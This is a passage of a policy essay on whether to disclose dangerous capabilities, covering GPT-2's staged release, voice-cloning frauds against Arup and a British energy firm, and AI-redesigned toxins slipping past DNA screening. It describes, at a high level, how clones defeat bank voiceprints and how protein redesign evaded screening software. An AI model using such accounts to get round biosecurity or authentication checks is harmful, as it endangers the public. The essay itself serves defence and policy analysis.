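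Many academics thought the announcement was hype because GPT-2 had much the same design as OpenAI's previous model and was simply ten times larger. But GPT-2 did perform better. In one standard test, a program has to guess the last word of a passage from its wider context. The previous best program was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 99 equally likely words. For GPT-2 the figure was 8.6, and for people it is one or two.

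Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who cited this result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, thought the fuss was useful because lawmakers would take more notice of a flat refusal to release a model than of a short delay. If he was right, withholding GPT-2 helped partly by drawing more attention to the warning, whether or not it kept the model from anybody.

In *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient, Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine, came very close to claiming that ignorance makes misuse more harmful. He distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons won't save anyone from fallout, but he argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin's retouchers could remove his executed rivals from photographs because few viewers knew this was possible. Photoshop later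 let schoolchildren do the same, but Zhang thought it did little damage because everybody had heard of it. He wanted OpenAI to publish the full model, after a short delay if necessary.

But this is a better argument for the announcement than for releasing the model, since OpenAI had already told the public what GPT-2 could do. Zhang replied that artists and hobbyists with access to a model reach people who would never read a research blog. That is true, though they could do much of that with the smaller versions.

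Photoshop is also a poor comparison for text. People used to treat a photograph as proof, but they have always known that someone can write down a lie. The danger of GPT-2 was that it could make lies easier to write. Zelikman was particularly worried about *astroturfing*, the faking of popular support. When people submitted fake comments supporting an American regulator's decision on internet rules, the nearly identical wording exposed them. A language model could word every comment differently. A reader who knows this still can't tell which commenters are real, and she can't call them all to check. She can trust all the comments less, but that is unfair to the real commenters.

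### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access for research. It asked Cornell to study how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute to study how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after the model was retrained on a particular subject. Under the standard agreement, partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could forbid publication on safety grounds.

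Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers found GPT-2's stories credible. In their first study, a person selected the better stories. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found these credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Their second study used no human selection. Each participant read one story about a North Korean ship and rated how clear, accurate and believable it was. On a ten-point scale, the average ratings were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest, with 200 readers for each. The difference between the two largest versions was small enough to be due to chance, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for releasing the full model.

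The readers' comments are better evidence of whether people had absorbed the February warning. Some suspected "fake news", and one objected that the story mentioned two long nuclear wars between America and North Korea. But in results written up eight months after the announcement, no reader suggested that the author wasn't human. The researchers don't seem to have asked directly, so some readers may have wondered without mentioning it. Even so, this is discouraging for anyone who hoped that publicity alone would make people wary.

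The Middlebury team made four models by training GPT-2 further (*fine-tuning* it) on small collections of white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. They then prompted each model with the start of a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The models quickly learned the vocabulary and most of the arguments, with lapses. For instance, the white supremacist model's output called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The experiment showed that extremists could make propaganda this way, but did not show that any had done so.

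OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the passages were human-written. That would be far too low for a large website. If a site received a million posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time about both kinds would catch 950 of the fakes but wrongly flag nearly 50,000 genuine posts. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The detector also did worse on passages shorter than about 70 words, which is a serious weakness if the danger is fake comments.

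### How the news reached imitators

OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some users discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to the press coverage. These users showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. By November OpenAI had found nobody writing code for misuse and reported no strong evidence of any misuse. The announcement therefore created an attention hazard, but apparently among people who couldn't do much with the idea. Monitoring forums would probably miss competent criminals and intelligence services, since they seldom plan in public, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

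The announcement was much more useful to people who could build models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter version OpenAI was still withholding. That same month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published a copy of the withheld version, which they had built because OpenAI wouldn't release it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of computing, which Google donated.

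Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 on 1 July. He changed his mind after other researchers persuaded him that laboratories should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous. His copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest official version. He explained in an *Addendum* that he was still withholding it, partly because releasing it might save someone else some of the work.

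The imitators needed so little help because OpenAI's announcement contained most of the method. OpenAI had taken a known design, made it bigger and trained it on more text. Once other groups had seen that this worked, they mainly needed money to copy it. In this respect GPT-2 was closer to Matt Blaze's master keys than to the flaws that Project Zero announces.

Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open copy of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because "The only secret was that it was possible" and any rich organisation could then build a similar model. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of wrongdoers to cause nearly all the harm, and thought these would mostly be organisations that could pay for such a model. EleutherAI therefore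 concluded that keeping the model from everyone else would prevent very little harm and would stop researchers without much money from studying it.

Nobody measured either percentage. The assumption about wrongdoers is plausible for election interference by governments but weaker for spam and fraud, where many small operators who would never train a model can together do a lot of damage. OpenAI thought its staged release had mainly affected attackers of low and middling skill.

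If publishing the paper did the damage, as EleutherAI claims, OpenAI could have prevented it by keeping quiet, though EleutherAI didn't draw that conclusion. EleutherAI could answer that others would soon have built such a model anyway, and it cites OpenAI's estimate that it led imitators by about six months at best. But that estimate is for people who had read OpenAI's work. Silence could have delayed attackers for longer, though it would also have kept defenders uninformed during that time.

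### What defenders did with the warning

Researchers working on defences responded quickly. In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019) presented Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles which readers trusted more than disinformation written by humans. Grover also detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong models, and that withholding one might make the threat worse. A serious propagandist could train something better than Grover, whose largest version had cost only $35,000. Even so, Zellers and colleagues first gave that version only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams in all, and released it to everyone some months later, when other large models were already public.

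OpenAI's work on detection weakened the argument that defenders need the model itself. Its detector with 95% accuracy used a different kind of program, which doesn't generate text the way GPT-2 does, and was trained on samples of GPT-2's writing. OpenAI had published a large set of such samples in May, six months before it released the full model. Samples help less against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%, and outsiders needed a model they could retrain to study that problem properly.

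### Judging the result

No large harm followed, most likely because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. Both supporters and critics of withholding the model could claim this outcome as a success. Zellers pointed out that propaganda has to convey a specific message consistently, and that neither GPT-2 nor Grover could do this without a lot of human labour. Withholding the model probably prevented little harm, because the Brown students' copy was public from August and OpenAI saw no widespread misuse in the months that followed.

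The warning's effect is harder to judge because nobody measured whether the public became harder to deceive. That would have required comparable surveys before and after the announcement, or a comparison between people who had heard of GPT-2 and people who hadn't. OpenAI asked none of its four partners to measure this, although it had said in February that the public would need to become more sceptical of what it read online.

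Five years later, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when GPT-2 was announced, recalled "very confident claims" in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). That description is a little harsh, since the announcement admitted so much doubt. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark says that well-founded forecasts of harm do eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

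Language models have since become far more persuasive. GPT-2 could only continue text, while current models can hold a long conversation and adapt their arguments to the person they are talking to. The lack of notable misuse in 2019 is therefore no guide to the harm people could do with current models.

After GPT-2, most laboratories tested their models, added safeguards and then released them rather than withholding them, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some that tried staged releases lost control of the timing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. Withholding returned to prominence in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Three of the seven people who signed the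 GPT-2 announcement, including Clark, had co-founded Anthropic.

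## Voice cloning fraud and OpenAI's Voice Engine

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call he thought was from his boss. The company's insurer believed the criminals had cloned the boss's voice. If so, they were making money from voice cloning while OpenAI was still searching forums for anyone misusing GPT-2. Five years later, OpenAI handled its own voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, much as it had handled GPT-2. It told the public what the tool could do but let very few people use it. By then, other companies were selling voice cloning to anyone who paid.

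### The boss on the telephone

The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports the account given by the insurer, Euler Hermes. The caller claimed to be the chief executive of the German parent company and asked a British executive to get money to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and paid. The caller then rang to say that the parent company had reimbursed him. Later that day he rang a third time and asked for another payment. The executive still had no doubts about the voice, but he refused because the reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call came from an Austrian number.

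Criminals had been impersonating bosses for years, mostly by email, and the usual advice was to telephone the boss and check. The executive believed he was already on the telephone with his boss. Ignorance of voice cloning is especially harmful here because even a careful person will keep relying on a check if they don't know it has stopped working.

But he could have stopped the fraud without knowing about cloning, by hanging up and calling his boss on a number he already had. That would have worked whether the caller was using software or was just a good mimic. A rule that a second person must approve any payment to a new account might also have stopped it. Knowing about cloning would have given him a better reason to follow such rules when the voice sounded right.

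The capability was already public when he took the call. Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, had demonstrated imitations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump in 2017, and by 2019 several companies sold similar software. He either hadn't heard about it or hadn't thought it relevant to a call from his boss.

The evidence that the criminals used AI is thin. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, believed they had used commercial software. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real, which makes his explanation possible but doesn't confirm it. The police closed their investigation with no suspect identified, and nobody could say how the software would have produced replies during a conversation. AI is a plausible explanation, but so is a human mimic talking to someone who expected to hear his boss.

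Several officials told the newspaper that this was the first crime they had heard of that clearly involved AI. But according to Packet Storm's *Forget email*, the BBC had reported in July that the security company Symantec knew of three similar cases, with losses in the millions. As with the phantom withdrawals at British banks, the people responsible for spotting a pattern had no shared record of the cases.

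### Fifteen transfers at Arup

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious until he joined a video conference with the finance chief and several other colleagues, all of them fakes. He then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Fortune (2024) put the total at HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, about a hundred times what the energy company lost. Arup declined to confirm the sum, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

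The Arup employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen. Asking before the first transfer would have taken him a few minutes. A rule requiring a second person to confirm large payments could have prevented or reduced the loss at any of the 15 transfers, which averaged more than HK$13 million each. Arup said in a statement reported in Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam* that nobody had compromised its internal systems, which the criminals did not need to do because they had persuaded someone with authority to pay.

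By 2024 deepfakes had been in the news for six years, and the energy company's story for more than four. Yet this fraud took far more money than the one in 2019, from a firm with over 18,000 employees and a chief information officer who said that it faced regular attacks. This suggests that ignorance that such fakes exist is not the whole problem.

A defender of the claim can reply that the employee was still ignorant of something more specific. He may well have known that software can fake a video of a politician without imagining that it could fill a meeting with fake versions of his colleagues. As Pozen observed of secrets, how much people know depends on how generally one describes the secret. The employee also looked for confirmation, as a wary person does, but he accepted a kind that the criminals could forge. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to act on, because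 developers would have to announce each new use of a known technique, and they rarely know which use criminals will choose.

The Arup case doesn't show that awareness is useless, because frauds that fail seldom make the news. One exception was reported by Bloomberg in July 2024. An executive at Ferrari had taken a call from a convincing imitation of the company's chief executive. He asked the caller which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. We can't tell from two cases how often suspicious people ask a question that exposes the fraud rather than accept a video call as proof.

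### What OpenAI told the public

On 29 March 2024, between the frauds at Arup and Ferrari, OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). It announced that Voice Engine could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second recording, and that OpenAI would not release it widely yet. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned to give as many as 100 developers access, but cut this to about ten after hearing from policymakers, teachers and others.

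The few partners with access had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI put a hidden mark in the audio to trace where a recording came from, and monitored how partners used the tool. One partner, a hospital group's neuroscience institute, had used it to give a young patient back something like her own voice after a brain tumour, working from the sound in a video she had made for a school project. Restricting access also kept the tool from other patients like her.

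Voice Engine had existed since late 2022. OpenAI began showing its abilities to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023 and used it that autumn to power the spoken voices in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The public could therefore hear the system for months without being told that it could copy almost anyone's voice. Late in 2023, a few partners also began testing the cloning in private. For the next three or four months Voice Engine was a quiet release, though the policymakers' briefings made it less secret.

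No known harm came of that silence, and much harm would have been surprising, because the public could already learn about voice cloning from other sources. In January 2023, Microsoft had described a system that needed only three seconds of speech, and the start-up ElevenLabs had opened its cloning tool to the public. Within days, people were using ElevenLabs' tool to imitate celebrities saying hateful things. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, and in February American regulators made AI voices in automated calls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2024) that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to anyone.

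Criminals and the public would therefore very likely have known about voice cloning without OpenAI. Withholding Voice Engine kept little from criminals, who could buy something similar, and announcing it told them little. The announcement also can't have done much to warn the public that cloning existed. Its most useful part was a list of recommendations for others, starting with a request that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

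OpenAI has kept cloning restricted ever since. More than a year after the announcement, BGR found that only a short list of partners had access. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, which OpenAI still limited to "eligible customers". Neither that post nor the current developer guide names Voice Engine, but Custom Voices does the same job and is probably its successor.

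OpenAI's guide requires the customer to upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice must match the sample. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise. A criminal could forge the consent with another cloning tool, but would then have little need for OpenAI's. Competitors' safeguards vary. xAI lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in early 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying someone without permission. OpenAI's caution probably reflects what it wants its name attached to more than how many cloned voices are in circulation.

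### Banks that accept a voice

A bank that uses voice authentication stores measurements of how a customer speaks, called a voiceprint, and compares them with the caller's voice. OpenAI's request that banks phase out voice authentication was more useful than most warnings about AI because it named a specific weakness and the institutions that could remove it. The weakness was already public, since a Vice reporter had used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account in February 2023. In November 2024, eight months after OpenAI's announcement, a BBC reporter got past the voice checks at Santander and Halifax in the same way.

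On 22 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that it terrified him that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top banking regulator, replied that the two might think about working together on it. Altman also warned that "some bad actor is going to release it", as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*, but if he meant voice cloning, legitimate companies had already been selling it for more than two years.

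There seems to be no public count of the banks that have stopped using voiceprints, so nobody outside the industry can say how much the warnings achieved. They clearly hadn't ended the practice after 16 months, because *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) still described voice authentication as widely used to secure financial accounts in November 2026. The paper also explains that a clone is a particular danger to such a system because engineers train it to recognise who a recording came from, and a good clone resembles its source in the ways the system measures. The system may therefore accept some clones that a human listener would reject.

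Banks had good reason to know about the risk, because they employ fraud specialists and had heard about it from journalists, OpenAI and a speaker at the Federal Reserve. Lloyds told Vice that its voice check was safer than traditional security questions, which may be true, because criminals can buy stolen birthdays and mothers' maiden names in bulk. Dropping the voiceprint helps only if the bank replaces it with something better, such as approval through an app on the customer's own phone. Banks must also generally refund consumers when somebody else breaks into their accounts, so those that kept voiceprints may have judged that they were losing little money through them. Many customers probably don't know that a clip from social media could help someone get into their account. If they knew, they could ask the bank to switch the feature off.

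### What the loss figures count

The FBI collects complaints about online crime from the public, and for 2025 it counted for the first time how many mentioned AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in total losses.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | Share linked to AI |
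|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

Most of the $893 million has little to do with telephone calls, though newspapers often quote it alongside stories about cloned voices. Investment fraud makes up 71%, with criminals using AI to write thousands of different chat messages or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Frauds like those at Arup and the energy company count as business email compromise, which covers fake instructions from a boss or supplier even when they come by telephone. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million, about 0.025% of all losses, and the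 FBI doesn't make clear whether all those calls used a clone.

All these figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to report. A woman who still thinks the caller was her son or a skilled human mimic won't mention AI. Another who has read about voice cloning may report it when the caller only sobbed "Mum, it's me" and she imagined the resemblance. Scammers used that trick long before cloning software existed. The first mistake makes the count too low and the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which is more common.

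AI-linked investment losses are far below total investment losses. The FBI argues that this is because many victims don't realise AI was involved, but it could also be because most of the criminals weren't using AI. Businesses reported only 135 AI-linked cases of email compromise, with an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all such cases. Cloning may make bigger thefts possible, or companies may investigate bigger thefts more carefully and so find the AI.

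The Federal Trade Commission, which keeps a separate count, also recorded its largest losses from investment scams, at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Its main categories are based on the story the criminal told, such as a fake investment or a relative in trouble, so they don't show how much AI contributed. Since the FBI did not record AI separately before 2025, neither agency can yet tell whether losses to voice cloning have risen or fallen as people have learned about it.

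### Hearing the difference

Experiments give little reason to trust careful listening as a defense against cloned voices. Mai and colleagues found in 2023 that listeners spotted fake speech about 73% of the time, and that playing them examples beforehand helped only slightly. When Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested clones from a commercial system, listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports the results of both studies.

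Tang and Groh ran a much larger experiment, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Each listener heard two recordings and said whether they came from the same person. Listeners said "same" 69% of the time when both were genuine recordings of one person, made on different occasions, and 59% of the time when the second was a clone. They said "same" 26% of the time when the recordings were of two different people.

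Cloned voices were thus only ten points less convincing than real ones, but listeners often doubted the real ones too. A mother who judged her son's calls only as well as these listeners did would doubt 31 of every 100 genuine calls, and would still believe a clone more often than not.

She would presumably do better with her own son. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials the listener couldn't name the first speaker, and they cite earlier research showing that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two people. Knowing her son's voice should therefore often keep her from mistaking a real recording of him for someone else. It might also make her more willing to accept a clone, since she knows how different he can sound with a cold or in tears. A small pilot by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying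 Familiarity Levels*, suggests that familiarity affects how people process real speech differently from how it affects their processing of synthetic speech. However, they tested whether listeners could recognise intonation, not whether a parent would be fooled.

In some ways, a cloned voice is also harder to detect in a scam call than in a laboratory test. The victim has no genuine recording for comparison, the line may be poor, and the caller tells her at once who is supposedly speaking. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) came closer to these conditions by using 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and listeners did worse than chance. They took hesitations, pauses and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but current software produces all of these. Advising people to listen for a flat, robotic voice therefore probably makes them easier to fool.

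### Knowing about the scam

Kirk's Scottish experiments tested how listeners judged recorded voices, but for fraud it matters more whether people who have heard of a scam lose less money to it. In 2019 the FINRA Foundation, an American investor education charity, worked with the Better Business Bureau and Stanford's Center on Longevity on *Exposed to Scams*, a survey of 1,408 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Bureau. Nearly half had ignored the approach, and about a quarter had lost money. Campaigners usually quote the survey's finding that people who already knew of a particular scam were 80% less likely to engage with it, and 40% less likely to lose money if they did engage.

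Taken at face value, those figures mean that informed people would be 20% as likely to engage, and those who did engage would be 60% as likely to pay, so the success rate would fall to 12% of what it was. In the simple model from the first section, publicity would then reduce harm unless it multiplied the number of attackers by more than eight.

The survey results probably overstate how much a warning helps. The researchers didn't control who knew about a scam, and people who keep up with such news may be more cautious anyway. The survey included only people who had eventually recognised the scam and reported it. Those who lost money may also be less willing to say they had known about the trick. Many ordinary scams fail once the target recognises the story, such as a win in a lottery she never entered. A warning may help less against voice cloning, because a call from a son who says he has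 crashed his car could be real.

An older field experiment avoids most of these problems. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe et al., 2014) tested warnings on people who had already fallen for telephone fraud. They were warned about either one particular scam or a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a mock version of the first scam. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. The specific warning produced more flat refusals, but its effect weakened over time, while the other warning's effect did not. This is good evidence that a warning can change what people do on a real telephone call, but it also gives reason to doubt that a single announcement will protect them for long. However, the caller was a stranger selling something, and a relative's voice is much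 harder to refuse.

In the Starling Bank survey cited earlier, 8% of British adults said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange. Some of them may have been thinking of their children. If there is even a small chance the call is genuine, paying can feel safer than refusing, and warning people about voice cloning doesn't remove that chance.

### Calling back

Ringing back removes all or nearly all of the risk. Criminals know this, so they tell a mother that her son's phone is broken, put a "lawyer" on the line or insist that she mustn't hang up. She may then need to ring a second number, such as his wife's or his office's.

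A company can turn this into a rule. If Arup had required someone to telephone the finance chief on a number already on file before it released any large payment, the employee in Hong Kong would not have needed to know anything about deepfakes, as long as the person who wrote the rule did. One informed manager can protect thousands of employees who never read the news, so an announcement is more useful to institutions than the first section's arithmetic suggests. But this also weakens the case for publicity a little, since a developer could brief many such managers privately, as OpenAI did with policymakers in 2023.

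In December 2024 the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word with their relatives, and Starling Bank had begun a similar campaign earlier that year. The idea is sensible, but families have to choose the word in advance, keep it off their phones and social media, and remember it during a distressing call. The Ferrari executive's method of asking a question that only the real person could answer needs no preparation, but it does require thinking clearly during the call.

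Banks and police forces now widely recommend family passwords, but published trials of them are hard to find. Scheibe's method would suit such a trial quite well. Families would sign up knowing that a test call might come in the next few months. Half would choose a password, and a researcher would later call the parents in a cloned voice and ask for money.

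## AI-designed toxins and the repair of DNA screening

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could help someone get past the checks that stop people from ordering the DNA for a toxin. Only a small industry could repair this weakness, whereas a warning about voice cloning is useful to anyone with a telephone. The researchers told a few of the companies concerned, and the public heard nothing for about 14 months.

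Biologists often order DNA from companies, which manufacture the requested sequence and ship it within days. Cells in the laboratory then use the DNA as instructions for building a protein. Some proteins are poisons, so the larger companies check who the customer is and run each order through software that looks for similarities to known toxins and germs. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries develop common standards for these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But AI design tools can now rewrite a protein so that the software no longer finds much similarity to the original, though the new version may still have the same effect.

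### Who heard first

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, found the problem while preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They worked only on computers and made no proteins. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they asked the top management of two large DNA makers to let them test the companies' screening against AI-redesigned versions of one toxin. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of these versions got through.

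Horvitz and Wittmann showed their results to a few trusted contacts, some of them in the US government. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that a White House biosecurity official brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalls a government adviser calling the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers were not responding to an attack, but it led them to copy how software companies handle emergencies. They formed a small confidential group with makers of DNA and of screening software, and set out to repair the weakness before telling the rest of the industry.

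Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at the research company RTX BBN, asked the group whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such a person could find the problem without being told. But the design tools were free online, so a stranger with the same skills could also have made the discovery, and secrecy could only give time for a repair.

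### A quick patch and a slow announcement

Wittmann says that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. The group then extended its tests to 72 proteins to find out whether the patch worked for more than one toxin. Around July 2024, it told the consortium's members about the weakness and the remedy at the same time. James Diggans, who chairs the consortium's board and was in the group, recalls that members were reassured to hear that the group had kept the matter quiet until it knew what to do. A public preprint followed in December 2024, and Science published the full paper on 2 October 2025.

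Before the repair, one screening tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from Science. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first describes the worst tool and the second is an average. Nobody knows how many of the designs would have been poisonous, since the researchers judged them only by computer prediction.

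Even so, secrecy succeeded here, for fairly clear reasons. A handful of firms make the screening software, so a few phone calls could reach most of the people able to fix it. The fix was technical, and the consortium gave the group a ready way to tell dozens of competing companies at once. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, a non-profit that works on the safety of biological research, adds that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so a check at that point can stop many different plans. In the first section's model, the patch cut the success rate without adding attackers. A public announcement in 2023 would have risked adding some, and ordinary people couldn't have used it to protect themselves.

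But the main DNA screening firms, which were responsible for protecting the public, knew about the capability almost immediately. The case therefore supports telling defenders in private, but not keeping a capability secret from everyone.

### Who was left out

Most of the consortium's members were outside the group and waited about nine months to hear about the flaw. Those using one of the patched programs may have been protected without knowing it, but a company running its own software would have remained exposed. Under its rules, Project Zero publishes the details of a software flaw 30 days after the patch. The group had no deadline, so nothing would have forced a decision if its members had disagreed about when to tell the rest of the consortium.

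It is hard to know whether the delay caused harm, because an order the old software missed would have looked like any other. A company that has kept records of its old orders could rescreen them with the new software, which seems well worth doing.

Customers lost little by not knowing, as they had no part in the screening, but it is harder to say the same of governments. The group consulted officials in several governments, but the others had no way of learning before the preprint that screening needed attention. Only governments can make a company screen its orders. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies. A better patch has no effect at a company that doesn't screen. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers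 must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

The same report argues for keeping a different secret, namely which companies screen their orders. If nobody outside the industry can tell, a criminal risks getting caught wherever he orders, so screening can deter people even if some companies don't do it. But honest customers then can't favour the ones that do. A legal duty to screen would avoid this problem, but legislators seldom pass one without a public argument about why it is needed. Private briefings were enough to repair the screening software, but they probably can't do much about companies that never installed any.

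The repair is also temporary. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the updated programs work well against the design tools now in wide use, and they cite laboratory work on harmless proteins that supports this. But they expect better design tools to defeat this kind of screening. Its replacement would have to predict what a protein does, and no such tool is ready to use. Diggans wants the whole exercise repeated every six months.

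### Releasing data in tiers

The group spent far longer deciding what to publish than making the repair. By Wittmann's account, the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some experts told them that nobody could build defences without the details, and others told them never to share such details. Science rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told The Tech that they were trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

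They published the paper but left the most sensitive material with IBBIS, which decides who may see it. The material has three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code. Applicants generally need an affiliation with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking. IBBIS explains its refusals, and applicants can reply. Horvitz arranged an endowment to keep the system running for years to come. The Tech reports that Science had never before published a paper on such terms.

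The researchers sorted the material by how much each item would help a wrongdoer who already had the free design tools. Much of it would hardly help at all, so the 2025 paper includes a good deal that the preprint had left out. Alexanian says that readers who had seen many vague papers about AI and biological weapons found this one more convincing because it had data. A warning without evidence may not persuade the people who need to act on it, which is an easily missed drawback of secrecy.

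Tiered access is an announced restricted release applied to data, and it has the same weakness. Once an approved reader has a copy, IBBIS can't take it back. Tiered access also favours people with recognised employers, though others build good defences too.

### Information hazards and a captured memo

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Besides the attention hazard, he distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. IBBIS's tiers address the data hazard but not the idea that AI might get a toxin past screening, which newspapers have already reported.

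Gregory Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, turned this into advice for biologists, who should consider the danger before they begin the work, estimate how much the result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most favours the good ones. One of their cases shows that withholding information can also go wrong. In 2013, researchers in California reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. Other laboratories later found one that did. They might have found it sooner if more people had been able to study the toxin from the start.

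The best historical evidence for the attention hazard comes from a computer that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American invasion in 2001. It had apparently belonged to al-Qaeda's military chief. In a message to him dated 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. The following month the two men started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

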